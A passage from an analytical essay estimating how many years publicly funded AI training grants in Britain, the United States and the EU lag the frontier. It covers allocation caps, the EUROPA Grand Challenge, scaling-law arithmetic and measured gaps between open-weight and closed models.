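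Review rules also favour modest requests. NAIRR reviewers look for evidence that a team has already worked at a similar scale, so a group without its own cluster has to build up through a series of awards. At DOE, expert panels for each discipline rank the proposals, and AI projects compete with projects from the rest of science. A simulation of exploding stars received 2.45 million Aurora node-hours in 2026, not much less than AuroraGPT received.

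ALCC caps each project's request at 2 million node-hours on Aurora, out of 16 million, and 2 million on Frontier, out of 20 million, according to DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. An earlier version of the rule allowed requests of up to a quarter of a machine's available time, which was 5.5 million node-hours on Frontier. A project can still win time on both machines at once, as a particle-physics team did in 2025 with 2 million node-hours on each, according to DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025). But a single training run can't be split between Aurora's Intel chips in Illinois and Frontier's AMD chips in Tennessee.

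Time limits discourage teams from saving their hours for a final burst of computing. ALCC now accepts requests for up to three years, but a team has to submit a renewal proposal for each year after the first. The programme also takes back part of each project's unused hours, on 1 November and 1 March in the current cycle, according to insideHPC.

### Spreading against concentrating

DOE says the purpose of its cap is "equitable distribution", and NSF argues that wide access lets many groups do research and training they could not otherwise afford. Much of this work doesn't need a large model. For example, doctoral students at the University of Utah are using NAIRR time to test whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy.

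The lag formula adds some support. Pooling a hundred equal awards into one shortens the lag by 1.2 years at the middle rate but leaves 99 teams with nothing. Pooling would be a poor way for a government to keep up with the leading companies, because the gain is fixed while the frontier keeps moving.

The argument for concentrating compute is that some useful models must exceed a certain size. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has trained two language models, of 1.6 and 13.6 billion parameters, on the health records of American veterans. They can process 4,096 tokens at a time, but the average patient's history is more than 126,000 tokens long. The team now has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora to build a 100-billion-parameter model that can take in long histories. By the six-operations rule, that is enough to train it on about 3.3 trillion tokens, if every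 parameter is active. If the time were split evenly among ten teams, none of them could do this. AuroraGPT's leaders also argue that methods worked out once at full scale will help other scientists build their own models.

Another Oak Ridge team has 750,000 Frontier node-hours, about the same amount, and plans to take Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, and train it further on biological networks. The team gets the benefit of a very large model without doing most of the training. I think concentration is easiest to justify for projects like the veterans' model, where the data are private and a general model that anyone can download is a poor substitute. For a general-purpose language model, most of the money would be spent repeating what others have already released.

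## The European Union: a share of the whole network for one model

In 2026 the European Commission promised one team up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's supercomputer network for a year to train a single general-purpose language model, with the stated aim of outperforming the state of the art. A team that used the whole allocation for one training run would be about 1.6 years behind the frontier in December 2026 at the middle efficiency rate. If only a third of it went to the final run, which is more realistic, the lag would be 1.9 years.

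The EU and 35 participating countries buy the network's supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). It had procured 12 machines by February 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The fastest is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, which ranked fifth in the world in November 2026.

### What most applicants get

EuroHPC offers small and medium-sized companies three ways to get free computing time for AI work. Playground is for beginners, who get access within two working days. Fast Lane gives up to 50,000 GPU-hours on a single machine for at most three months, and EuroHPC promises a decision within four working days (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours apply for Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year, and a panel of experts reviews their applications.

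These company routes can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). A separate route for scientists, with fixed six-month allocations, can use up to 25%. Most of the rest goes to ordinary scientific computing.

The choice of machine matters more in the EU than in Britain. A full Fast Lane award of 50,000 hours on JUPITER's chips is 2.9 years behind the frontier at the middle rate. The same number of hours on Leonardo, an Italian machine with older A100 chips, is 3.2 years behind.

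*The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) counts 145 million node-hours awarded to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. If all those hours had been on GPU nodes like those of Finland's LUMI supercomputer, the average project would have had the equivalent of about 95,000 H100-hours. The true average is lower because many of the nodes have no GPUs.

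### Two Grand Challenges

The Commission first tried larger awards with the Large AI Grand Challenge, launched in November 2023. Four of the 94 proposals won, from Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde and Textgain. The four companies shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. The rules set each winner's award at 2 million hours, according to Cineca's *Large AI Grand Challenge*. EuroHPC then gave a fifth company, Multiverse Computing, 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 in Spain, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

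Each winner had a year to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters. Two million hours on Leonardo come to about 7.9e23 FLOP, which would leave a team 2.2 years behind the frontier in December 2026.

The second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, opened on 13 February 2026 with a much larger target and only one winner to be chosen. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets a minimum model size equivalent to 400 billion parameters and recommends a mixture-of-experts design. A company had to lead each bid, and bidders needed experience building models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). The winner must publish the model's weights.

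On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, formerly iGenius. Its partners include two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation. Domyn has trained large models before, including ones with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said in June that the consortium would train the model from scratch and release it within a year, as Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. By late October the plan was to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to 葉 (2026) in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*. On 20 October Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it had trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the training took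 about 3.1e23 FLOP, the same as gpt-oss-20b.

### What 2.5% is worth

The Commission has described the prize only as a percentage, so its size in GPU-hours depends on how many chips the network has. JUPITER has roughly 24,000 of the GH200 chips that Isambard-AI uses. Over a year, 2.5% of them would supply

24,000 × 8,760 × 0.025 ≈ 5.3 million GPU-hours

or 6.6e24 FLOP. That is the same as running 600 of JUPITER's chips all year.

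The other three large machines together add about half as much compute as JUPITER. LUMI has about 11,900 of the AMD chips used in Oak Ridge's Frontier, Leonardo has about 13,800 A100s, and MareNostrum 5 has about 4,500 H100s. Adjusted for chip speed, each machine is equivalent to about 4,500 H100s. With JUPITER, the network has about 37,500 H100-equivalents, and 2.5% of that for a year is 8.2 million H100-hours, or 1.0e25 FLOP. The three chip counts are approximate, but if all were 20% too high or too low, the lag would change by only about a week.

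JUPITER's figure is less certain. Helmholtz's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025) gives an expected speed of more than 70 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to 35,000 H100s at their ordinary 8-bit speed. Chip makers often quote a higher speed that applies only to data with many zeros, which may explain the difference. Using the 70-exaflop figure as stated would shorten the lag by less than a month.

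A bigger uncertainty is what "capacity" means. EuroHPC controls only part of each machine, and the host countries keep the rest. PRACE, an older European partnership for sharing supercomputers, puts EuroHPC's share at 35 to 50%. If the 2.5% applies only to that share, the prize falls to between 2.9 and 4.1 million H100-hours. The wording "up to" also allows EuroHPC to give less.

| Compute in the final run | H100-hours | FLOP | Lag at *a* = 3 | at *a* = 10 | at *a* = 60 |
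|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of JUPITER | 5.3 million | 6.6e24 | 2.4 years | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2.5% of the four large machines | 8.2 million | 1.0e25 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2.5% of EuroHPC's part, if that is half | 4.1 million | 5.1e24 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| a third of the 8.2 million hours | 2.7 million | 3.4e24 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

At a rate of 5, the full 8.2 million hours give a lag of 1.9 years. The last column is the least certain because its lags correspond to models newer than Grok 4.

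Domyn (2026) calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever granted, but it is about half the size of AuroraGPT's award in the United States. FAU's *Gauss AI Compute Competition opened* (2025) describes a German competition that offered up to 15 million hours on JUPITER over six months, though for several projects.

Whether the prize is big enough to train a 500-billion-parameter model depends on how many parameters are active for each token. If all of them were, 1.0e25 FLOP would cover only 3.4 trillion tokens, about a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With about 130 billion active, the same compute would cover the 13 trillion tokens that Domyn used for its small model. The Commission's preference for mixture-of-experts designs makes sense because a conventional model of that size would be undertrained.

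### Compute outside the final run

These lags all assume that the final training run uses the entire prize. In practice, a team must first find out which design, data mixture and training settings work, and some large runs fail partway through. Epoch AI has estimated that final runs used only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A company inventing new methods needs more experiments than one copying published designs, so a third is a reasonable assumption for EUROPA.

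Preparing data also takes compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes, because generation doesn't involve updating the model. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2e23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 2% of the prize. The actual share would be higher, since chips sit idle more often during generation than during training, and developers discard much of what their models write. EUROPA has a particular reason to generate or translate text, because some of the EU's 24 official languages, such as Maltese and Irish, have little text online.

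Reinforcement learning, the usual way to teach a model to reason, combines the two uses of compute. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the developer then trains it on which attempts succeeded. The finished model's training compute includes this work but not the trial runs that come first. A small team has a strong incentive to spend compute hours on reinforcement learning, because teaching a model to reason saves so much pre-training.

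If the final run got a third of the 8.2 million hours, it would have 2.7 million, almost exactly DeepSeek-V3's budget. At the middle rate, the lag would rise from 1.6 to 1.9 years, so the model would match the frontier of early 2025, around the launch of Grok 3. At a rate of 5, the lag would rise to 2.3 years. If EuroHPC also spread the hours evenly through the year, the final run would take four months and its methods would be four months old at the end, adding about two months to the lag.

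On the less generous reading of "capacity", the prize is 2.5% of half the network. If a third of that reaches the final run, the run has 1.4 million hours, the size of the largest British grant.

A single run can't span JUPITER's Nvidia chips and LUMI's AMD chips, but the team could reduce the loss by running experiments and data generation on whichever machine is free and saving the JUPITER hours for the final run.

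### The consortium's own chips

Press reports suggest that EUROPA has private computing power in addition to public machines. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that the consortium has its own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes Colosseum, a supercomputer that Domyn is still developing and for which it claims more than 115 exaflops.

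These are almost certainly the same machine. Nvidia's headline speed for a Blackwell chip is 20,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, so 5,760 of them come to 115 exaflops. In June, Domyn announced that it "is building" a supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates, but gave no chip count. Clubic therefore seems to have reported a planned cluster as an existing one.

If Colosseum opens in time, it could contribute far more compute than the Commission's prize. Its 5,760 Blackwells, running all year at 35% of peak, would supply about 1.6e26 FLOP, or 15 times as much as the prize's 8.2 million hours. Using all of that for one training run would cut the lag to about 0.9 years at the middle rate, although Domyn presumably also wants the machine for its paying customers. If EUROPA relied mainly on Colosseum, its results would show what a well-funded company can do with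 some public help, and would be poor evidence about public computing.

### Outperforming the state of the art

The Commission wants the model to outperform "state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks". If the final run gets 3.4e24 FLOP, EUROPA's methods would have to be about 300 times as efficient as OpenAI's to match GPT-6 Astra, which the New York Times puts at just under 1e27 FLOP. To match the fivefold growth line for December 2026, they would have to be about 1,400 times as efficient. Nothing in Domyn's record suggests an advantage that large. If its methods were ten times less efficient than the best, as is common for smaller developers, the lag would be 2.4 years.

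The frontier will also have moved beyond its December 2026 level by the time the model is released. If Domyn releases it in June 2027, a year after the award, the middle estimate of the lag is 2.1 years, so the model would match the leading models of about May 2025. EuroHPC's next two big machines will arrive too late to help much. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 for Alice Recoque in France, and Lilly's *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 for LUMI-AI.

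According to the recitals of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the best of the EU's current AI supercomputing centres are suited to "mainly middle-range AI models", and the next frontier models will need at least three to four times as many chips as the largest of those centres has. An earlier Council draft put the largest centre at 25,000 chips. EUROPA's share of the network amounts to about 940 H100s running all year.

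Sharka argues that Europe already has the computing it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less than serving it to hundreds of millions of people. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that Europe has enough for training. EuroHPC's four large machines, running together for a year, would supply about 4.1e26 FLOP, which is somewhat less than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and the prize provides a fortieth of that supply.

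Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the project will show that "we can match the best while staying true to our values". The Commission has better arguments, which are that Europe should be able to build large models on its own machines and that public bodies and companies should have an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages. Clubic sees the project as urgent because Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline for foreign users for a time in 2026. A hospital or court that runs a model on its own computers doesn't face that risk, and a model a couple of years behind the frontier may be good enough for its work.

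Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, has responded differently to the same shortage of compute. It is holding a €125 million competition for up to three new AI laboratories and tells applicants to look for a new kind of architecture instead of trying to catch up with OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. This is the more sensible approach if the aim is to overtake the leaders, since only a very large jump in efficiency could make up for a compute gap of several hundredfold. EUROPA has a better chance of leading on tasks in Latvian or Maltese, where the largest companies have less reason to try hard, and the phrase "a range of relevant tasks" is loose enough to include them.

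## Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag is growing for almost every grant, even though the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. If grants stay the same size, the lag grows by about 0.4 years per year at the middle efficiency rate. Britain's planned expansion would slow this to about 0.26 years per year.

The table compares the three programmes in December 2026, at the middle rate. The last column accounts for quotas and time limits in Britain and the United States, and for trial runs in the EU.

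| | Small award (H100-hours) | Lag | Largest award (H100-hours) | Lag | Largest award, after allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 10,000 | 3.3 years | 1.4 million | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| United States | 1,600 | 3.8 | 15 million | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| European Union | 50,000 | 2.9 | 8.2 million | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The largest awards differ in their lag behind the frontier by at most about half a year, which is less than the difference between small and large awards in any one jurisdiction.

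### Why steady efficiency gains don't close the gap

The lag is the logarithm of the compute gap, divided by ln *a* + ln *g*. Over a year, the largest training runs grow by a factor of *g* and the grant by a factor of *p*, so the logarithm of the gap rises by ln *g* − ln *p*. The divisor stays the same as long as the rates do. Each year the lag therefore changes by

**(ln g − ln p) / (ln a + ln g)**

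With *g* at 5, *a* at 10 and a flat grant, that is 1.61 / 3.91, or 0.41 years. The formula doesn't include the size of the grant, so a 10,000-hour project and AuroraGPT fall behind at the same rate.

Many people would expect a tenfold yearly fall in compute requirements to bring a grant-holder closer to the leaders. What it does is set the speed at which the grant-holder moves through the leaders' past. Each calendar year, the date of the newest frontier model that the grant can match moves forward by

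(ln a + ln p) / (ln a + ln g)

years. For a flat grant at the middle rate this is 0.59, or about seven months. The largest British grant matches the frontier of November 2024 today, and a grant of the same size will match that of mid-2025 a year from now. The leaders will have moved on by 12 months in the meantime. A higher efficiency rate makes the lag shorter at any given moment and slows its growth, but as long as *g* is larger than *p*, the grant-holder always covers less than a year per year.

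| Yearly growth of the grant | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +0.59 years | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| 1.8-fold (UK plan) | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.18 |
| threefold | +0.19 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| fivefold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lag can also shrink if the efficiency rate rises enough. Today's rate must be more than *g* / *p* times the rate at the time of the matched frontier model. If the rate was 10 two years ago, it would have to be above 50 now for a flat grant, or above 27 for a grant growing 1.8-fold a year. Even a permanent jump from 10 to 60 would shorten a flat grant's lag by only two or three weeks a year. After about two years, the whole lag period would lie after the jump, and the lag would start growing again by 0.28 years a year.

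The delay before new capabilities come within reach grows faster than the lag. With a flat grant at the middle rate, this delay is 0.7 years longer for each year's new frontier than for the previous year's.

### How fast public allocations grow

The British government's planned twentyfold expansion over five years equals 1.8-fold growth a year. If each project's share of the machines stayed the same, the largest grant's lag would rise from 2.0 years now to 3.3 after five years, compared with 4.1 if grants stayed flat. If the number of projects also doubled in that time, each grant would grow 1.6-fold a year. Holding the lag steady would take fivefold growth a year, or about 3,100-fold over five years. Growth so far has been slower than planned, since Zenith added only about 27% to Isambard-AI's capacity a year after that machine fully opened.

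Public machines elsewhere have a similar record. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025. The computing power of the fastest company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the fastest government and university machines grew 1.9-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.6 to 2.2. The public share of total computing power in the data fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. El Capitan, the largest public machine in the data, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus.

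Their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably even lower. More recent figures from Epoch AI show that the five largest cloud and internet companies held about 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This increase is consistent with a shrinking public share but doesn't measure it directly.

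A grant that grew as fast as the average leading company machine, 2.7-fold a year, would still fall about 0.16 years further behind the frontier each year. Companies' training runs have grown faster than their machines partly because the runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. A grant-holder can't gain compute this way, because a grant is a fixed number of chip-hours and a longer run has to use fewer chips.

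The largest single awards have grown much faster than the machines. The four original winners of the EU's first Grand Challenge got about 8e23 FLOP each, and EUROPA's prize is about 1e25 FLOP, 13 times as much. The two competitions opened 27 months apart, so the top award grew about threefold a year. The total compute on offer grew only about threefold over those 27 months, and the rest of the increase came from choosing one winner instead of four. In the United States, AuroraGPT's time on Aurora rose from 770,000 node-hours in 2025 to 3 million in 2026 on the same machine.

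Single projects can't keep taking a larger share of public compute for long. AuroraGPT has about 3% of Aurora's yearly capacity, and if its award kept growing fourfold a year, it would need the whole machine in two and a half years. EUROPA's share, growing threefold a year, would reach the entire network in a little over three years. After that, awards could grow only as fast as governments bought new machines. The two that opened in the United States in November 2026, Lux and Horizon, together supply about 30% as much compute as Aurora. The EU's next two large machines are due in 2027.

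### Whether the largest runs are still growing

The fivefold growth rate describes the largest training runs, but the best models don't always come from them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year, according to Epoch AI. Each previous GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 1e27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5, according to Transformer.

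OpenAI improved GPT-5 mainly through post-training. Until September 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then reduced the pre-training needed roughly tenfold and made extra post-training far more productive. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the experiments would have taken too long while competitors were gaining. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

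Epoch also notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. The lag measures distance from the most capable models, so this rate arguably suits those years better than 5. Drawing the frontier line from GPT-4 at 1.55-fold a year has three effects at the middle efficiency rate:

- The lag of a 1e24 FLOP grant in December 2026 falls from 2.2 years to 1.7.
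- The lag of a flat grant grows by 0.16 years a year instead of 0.41.
- The lag of a grant growing 1.8-fold a year shrinks by about three weeks a year.

These figures are the best evidence that public programmes might be keeping up, but they depend on a saving in compute that developers could make only once. Post-training used very little compute at first, but one estimate that Epoch cites is that it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and any further increase adds substantially to the total. In September 2025, Epoch expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

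That prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The New York Times count of just under 1e27 FLOP for Astra is about twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch believes took slightly more compute to train than GPT-4.5. Compute grew about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Astra. At that rate, the lag grows by 0.32 years a year for a flat grant and by 0.15 for a grant growing 1.8-fold a year.

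Reinforcement learning also affects how much computation a grant-holder gets from each hour. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% during pre-training. The 35% used to convert public grants is therefore optimistic for a team that spends many of its hours on reinforcement learning. If the whole grant ran at 12.5%, the lag would be about three months longer. However, Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, although the data are thin. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), companies were still concentrating on scaling it up at the start of 2026.

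Companies have the hardware for further growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the computing power available to OpenAI grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. About half of it went to serving customers in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 35% of peak, it could do 1.4e27 FLOP in a month, more than the reported total for Astra. It could complete a run at the level of the fivefold line for December 2026 in less than four months.

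Growth in frontier training compute may slow within a few years. The longest training runs are approaching a practical limit of about nine months, which Epoch AI expects them to reach around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Companies could make up for this by using more chips, but the chip supply is also limited. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their use kept growing fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold, they would use about 80% of it within five years. To keep growing fourfold after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

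If frontier growth then fell to 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of quarterly chip sales, a flat grant's lag would still increase by 0.28 years a year, and the lag of a grant growing 1.8-fold a year would increase by 0.10 years a year.

A slowdown also takes time to affect grant-holders, because their lag depends on how fast compute was growing when the leaders trained the models a grant can match now. A flat grant of 1e24 FLOP will match Grok 4 in spring 2028 at the middle rate. Until then, its lag depends on how fast compute grew before Grok 4's release in July 2025, whatever the leading companies do in 2027.

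### A narrower gap with a longer lag

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. Their argument rests on diminishing returns. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and take its relation to training compute from the Chinchilla scaling law:

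loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute, and the loss cannot fall below 1.7 however much compute is used. Five times as much compute removes only 22% of the loss above 1.7.

The paper compares a leading company with somebody who spends $1,000 on training every year. Both start with the same budget. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The company also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its training compute grows fivefold a year. The gap in loss starts at zero and widens as the company's spending grows. Later it narrows, because both models approach the same minimum loss and the company has less room left to improve.

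With these numbers, the gap peaks 3.3 years after the small budget was last enough for a leading model. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, it peaks after about ten years.

The same model can describe a public grant if growth in the grant's size replaces the fall in hardware prices. A grant of 1e24 FLOP matches the largest training runs of about September 2021. If the grant's size stays constant and the other rates take their middle values, the gap in loss peaked in late 2023.

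| Date | Lag of a flat 1e24 FLOP grant | Gap in loss, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0.9 years | 100% |
| December 2026 | 2.2 | 58% |
| December 2031 | 4.2 | 12% |

The lag nearly doubles between 2026 and 2031, while the loss gap falls by about four-fifths. Each year of frontier progress lowers the loss by less than the year before, so a grant-holder can be more years behind and still have a smaller loss gap. Using the paper's own rates, the lag also grows, by 0.48 years per year.

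Whether a narrowing gap in loss matters in practice depends on how capability relates to loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson suggest that MMLU scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap in scores also widens and then narrows. They calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell with 95% confidence which of two models predicts the text better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. For the grant in the table, that is roughly 120 tokens now and 550 in 2031.

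Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the gap between the best model and the overall leader shrank rapidly. But that comparison is based on the cost of running a model, which has fallen faster than the cost of training one. For training, they had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, and by that measure the gap looks constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

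On capability scales with no ceiling, the gap keeps growing. Ho and colleagues' common scale for benchmarks rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, so the leaders' growing compute advantage over a flat grant adds 0.27 points to the gap each year, indefinitely. By comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 points apart. The regression by Mertens and colleagues also has no ceiling. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

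The choice of measure changes the result. Suppose the best model answers 95% of a test's questions correctly. By that regression, a model with the same methods and 4,900 times less compute, the present gap for a 1e24 grant, would get 51%. After another year at the middle rates, the scores would be 98.6% and 69%. The difference would narrow from 44 percentage points to 29, but the smaller model would make 22 times as many mistakes as the larger one, up from 10 times. On a task that needs ten correct answers in a row, the larger model's success rate would rise from 60% to 87%, and the smaller model's from 0.1% to under 3%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson similarly find that the leaders keep their advantage for longer on tasks with more steps.

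Recent progress at the frontier also fits poorly with the idea that extra resources add little capability. Epoch's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In the independent blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 would gain from its extra pre-training, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. This doesn't contradict the scaling law in the *Meek Models* paper, which already includes diminishing returns, but it counts against the stronger claim that returns to pre-training had collapsed.

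Thompson is also an author of the study by Mertens and colleagues, which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that compute accounts for a growing share of the best model's performance, from 77% in their first period to 88% in their last, and that developers without comparable compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. The two papers are compatible if this study concerns the gap at the frontier and the other concerns the gap on tasks with a ceiling. Mertens and colleagues also find that better methods matter much more for reaching a fixed score with a small model.

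Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Their argument assumes that all models are learning to predict the same human text, but a model that learns by trial and error can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain. Epoch AI adds that scaling up reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks that it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. A grant-holder's model may predict text almost as well as the leading models and still be unable to do those tasks.

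The paper also excludes competition, where a small advantage can decide most contests. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes benefits when the performance gap narrows, and the age of the equivalent frontier model matters little to it. A security team facing attackers with newer models has more reason to care about the lag in years.

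## What open-weight models already put within reach

A team with a public grant can download a model instead of training one from scratch. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best commercial one on a broad measure of ability. A team that trained its own model on a grant would be one to five years behind, depending on the size of the grant and the efficiency rate. For general work with language, code and reasoning, how good a model the team can use therefore depends on what it can download, and the grant determines what the team can do with that model.

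### Measuring the gap

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the most careful measurement of the gap in May 2026. They found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open model, found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better, and counted the time since then as the lag.

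Because the scores are uncertain by several points, Edwards and Emberson judged whether a closed model was "significantly better" by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. They counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient test. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's lengthens the average lag to six months.

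Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the strict rule Kimi had not yet caught up with the November 2025 frontier. But the lenient rule can count the two scores as a match because their uncertainty ranges mostly overlap.

The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points since January 2023. The gap may have widened a little, but the choice of rule affects the estimate more than the passage of time does.

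The most recent measurement, in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

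This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Most of the flagship releases Raschka lists were two to six months behind at launch.

These figures probably make open models look better than they are. Their developers may train harder for public tests than closed developers do, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, and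 no index can include those.

### Cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

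The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

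AISI warns readers not to infer anything about other capabilities from this result. It also says the result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later tests justify that second warning. In a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees with AISI about GLM-5.2's cyber ability, but CAISI (2026) found a longer lag of six months in the model's overall ability.

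| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025, general ability | best at each date since 2023 | 3 months |
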